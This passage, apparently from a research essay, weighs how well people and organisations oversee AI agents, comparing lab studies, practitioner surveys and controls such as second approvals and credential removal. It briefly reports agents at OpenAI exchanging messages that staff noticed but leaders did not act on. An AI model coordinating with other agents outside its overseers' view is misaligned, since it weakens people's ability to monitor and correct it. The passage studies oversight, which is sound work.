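Mistakes were also far more common in the laboratory. Cabrera's participants saw the system fail on 8 of 30 items, while serious incidents were extremely rare in Anthropic's tests. People pay less attention to a system that nearly always works, so these experiments may overstate how well anyone would catch a rare failure. The experiments also began after somebody had discovered the weakness, described it correctly and told the person making the decision. At OpenAI, the staff who saw agents exchanging messages were not the leaders in charge of the response,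 and an experiment with one person at a screen cannot show whether a warning from the staff would have reached the leaders.

Organisations can also do better than their individual members by requiring a second person's approval, delaying deletions or taking a credential away, so that one careless click need not cause harm. The two surveys of practitioners are closer to real work than the experiments, but they describe what individuals do, and a third of Wu and colleagues' respondents were freelance or independent developers. The surveys do not show how often an employer's other controls stop an action that a developer has carelessly approved.

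A company with many teams could test this more directly by giving a randomly chosen half of them a tested list of everything their agents can reach, then counting how many unnecessary credentials each half removes within a month.
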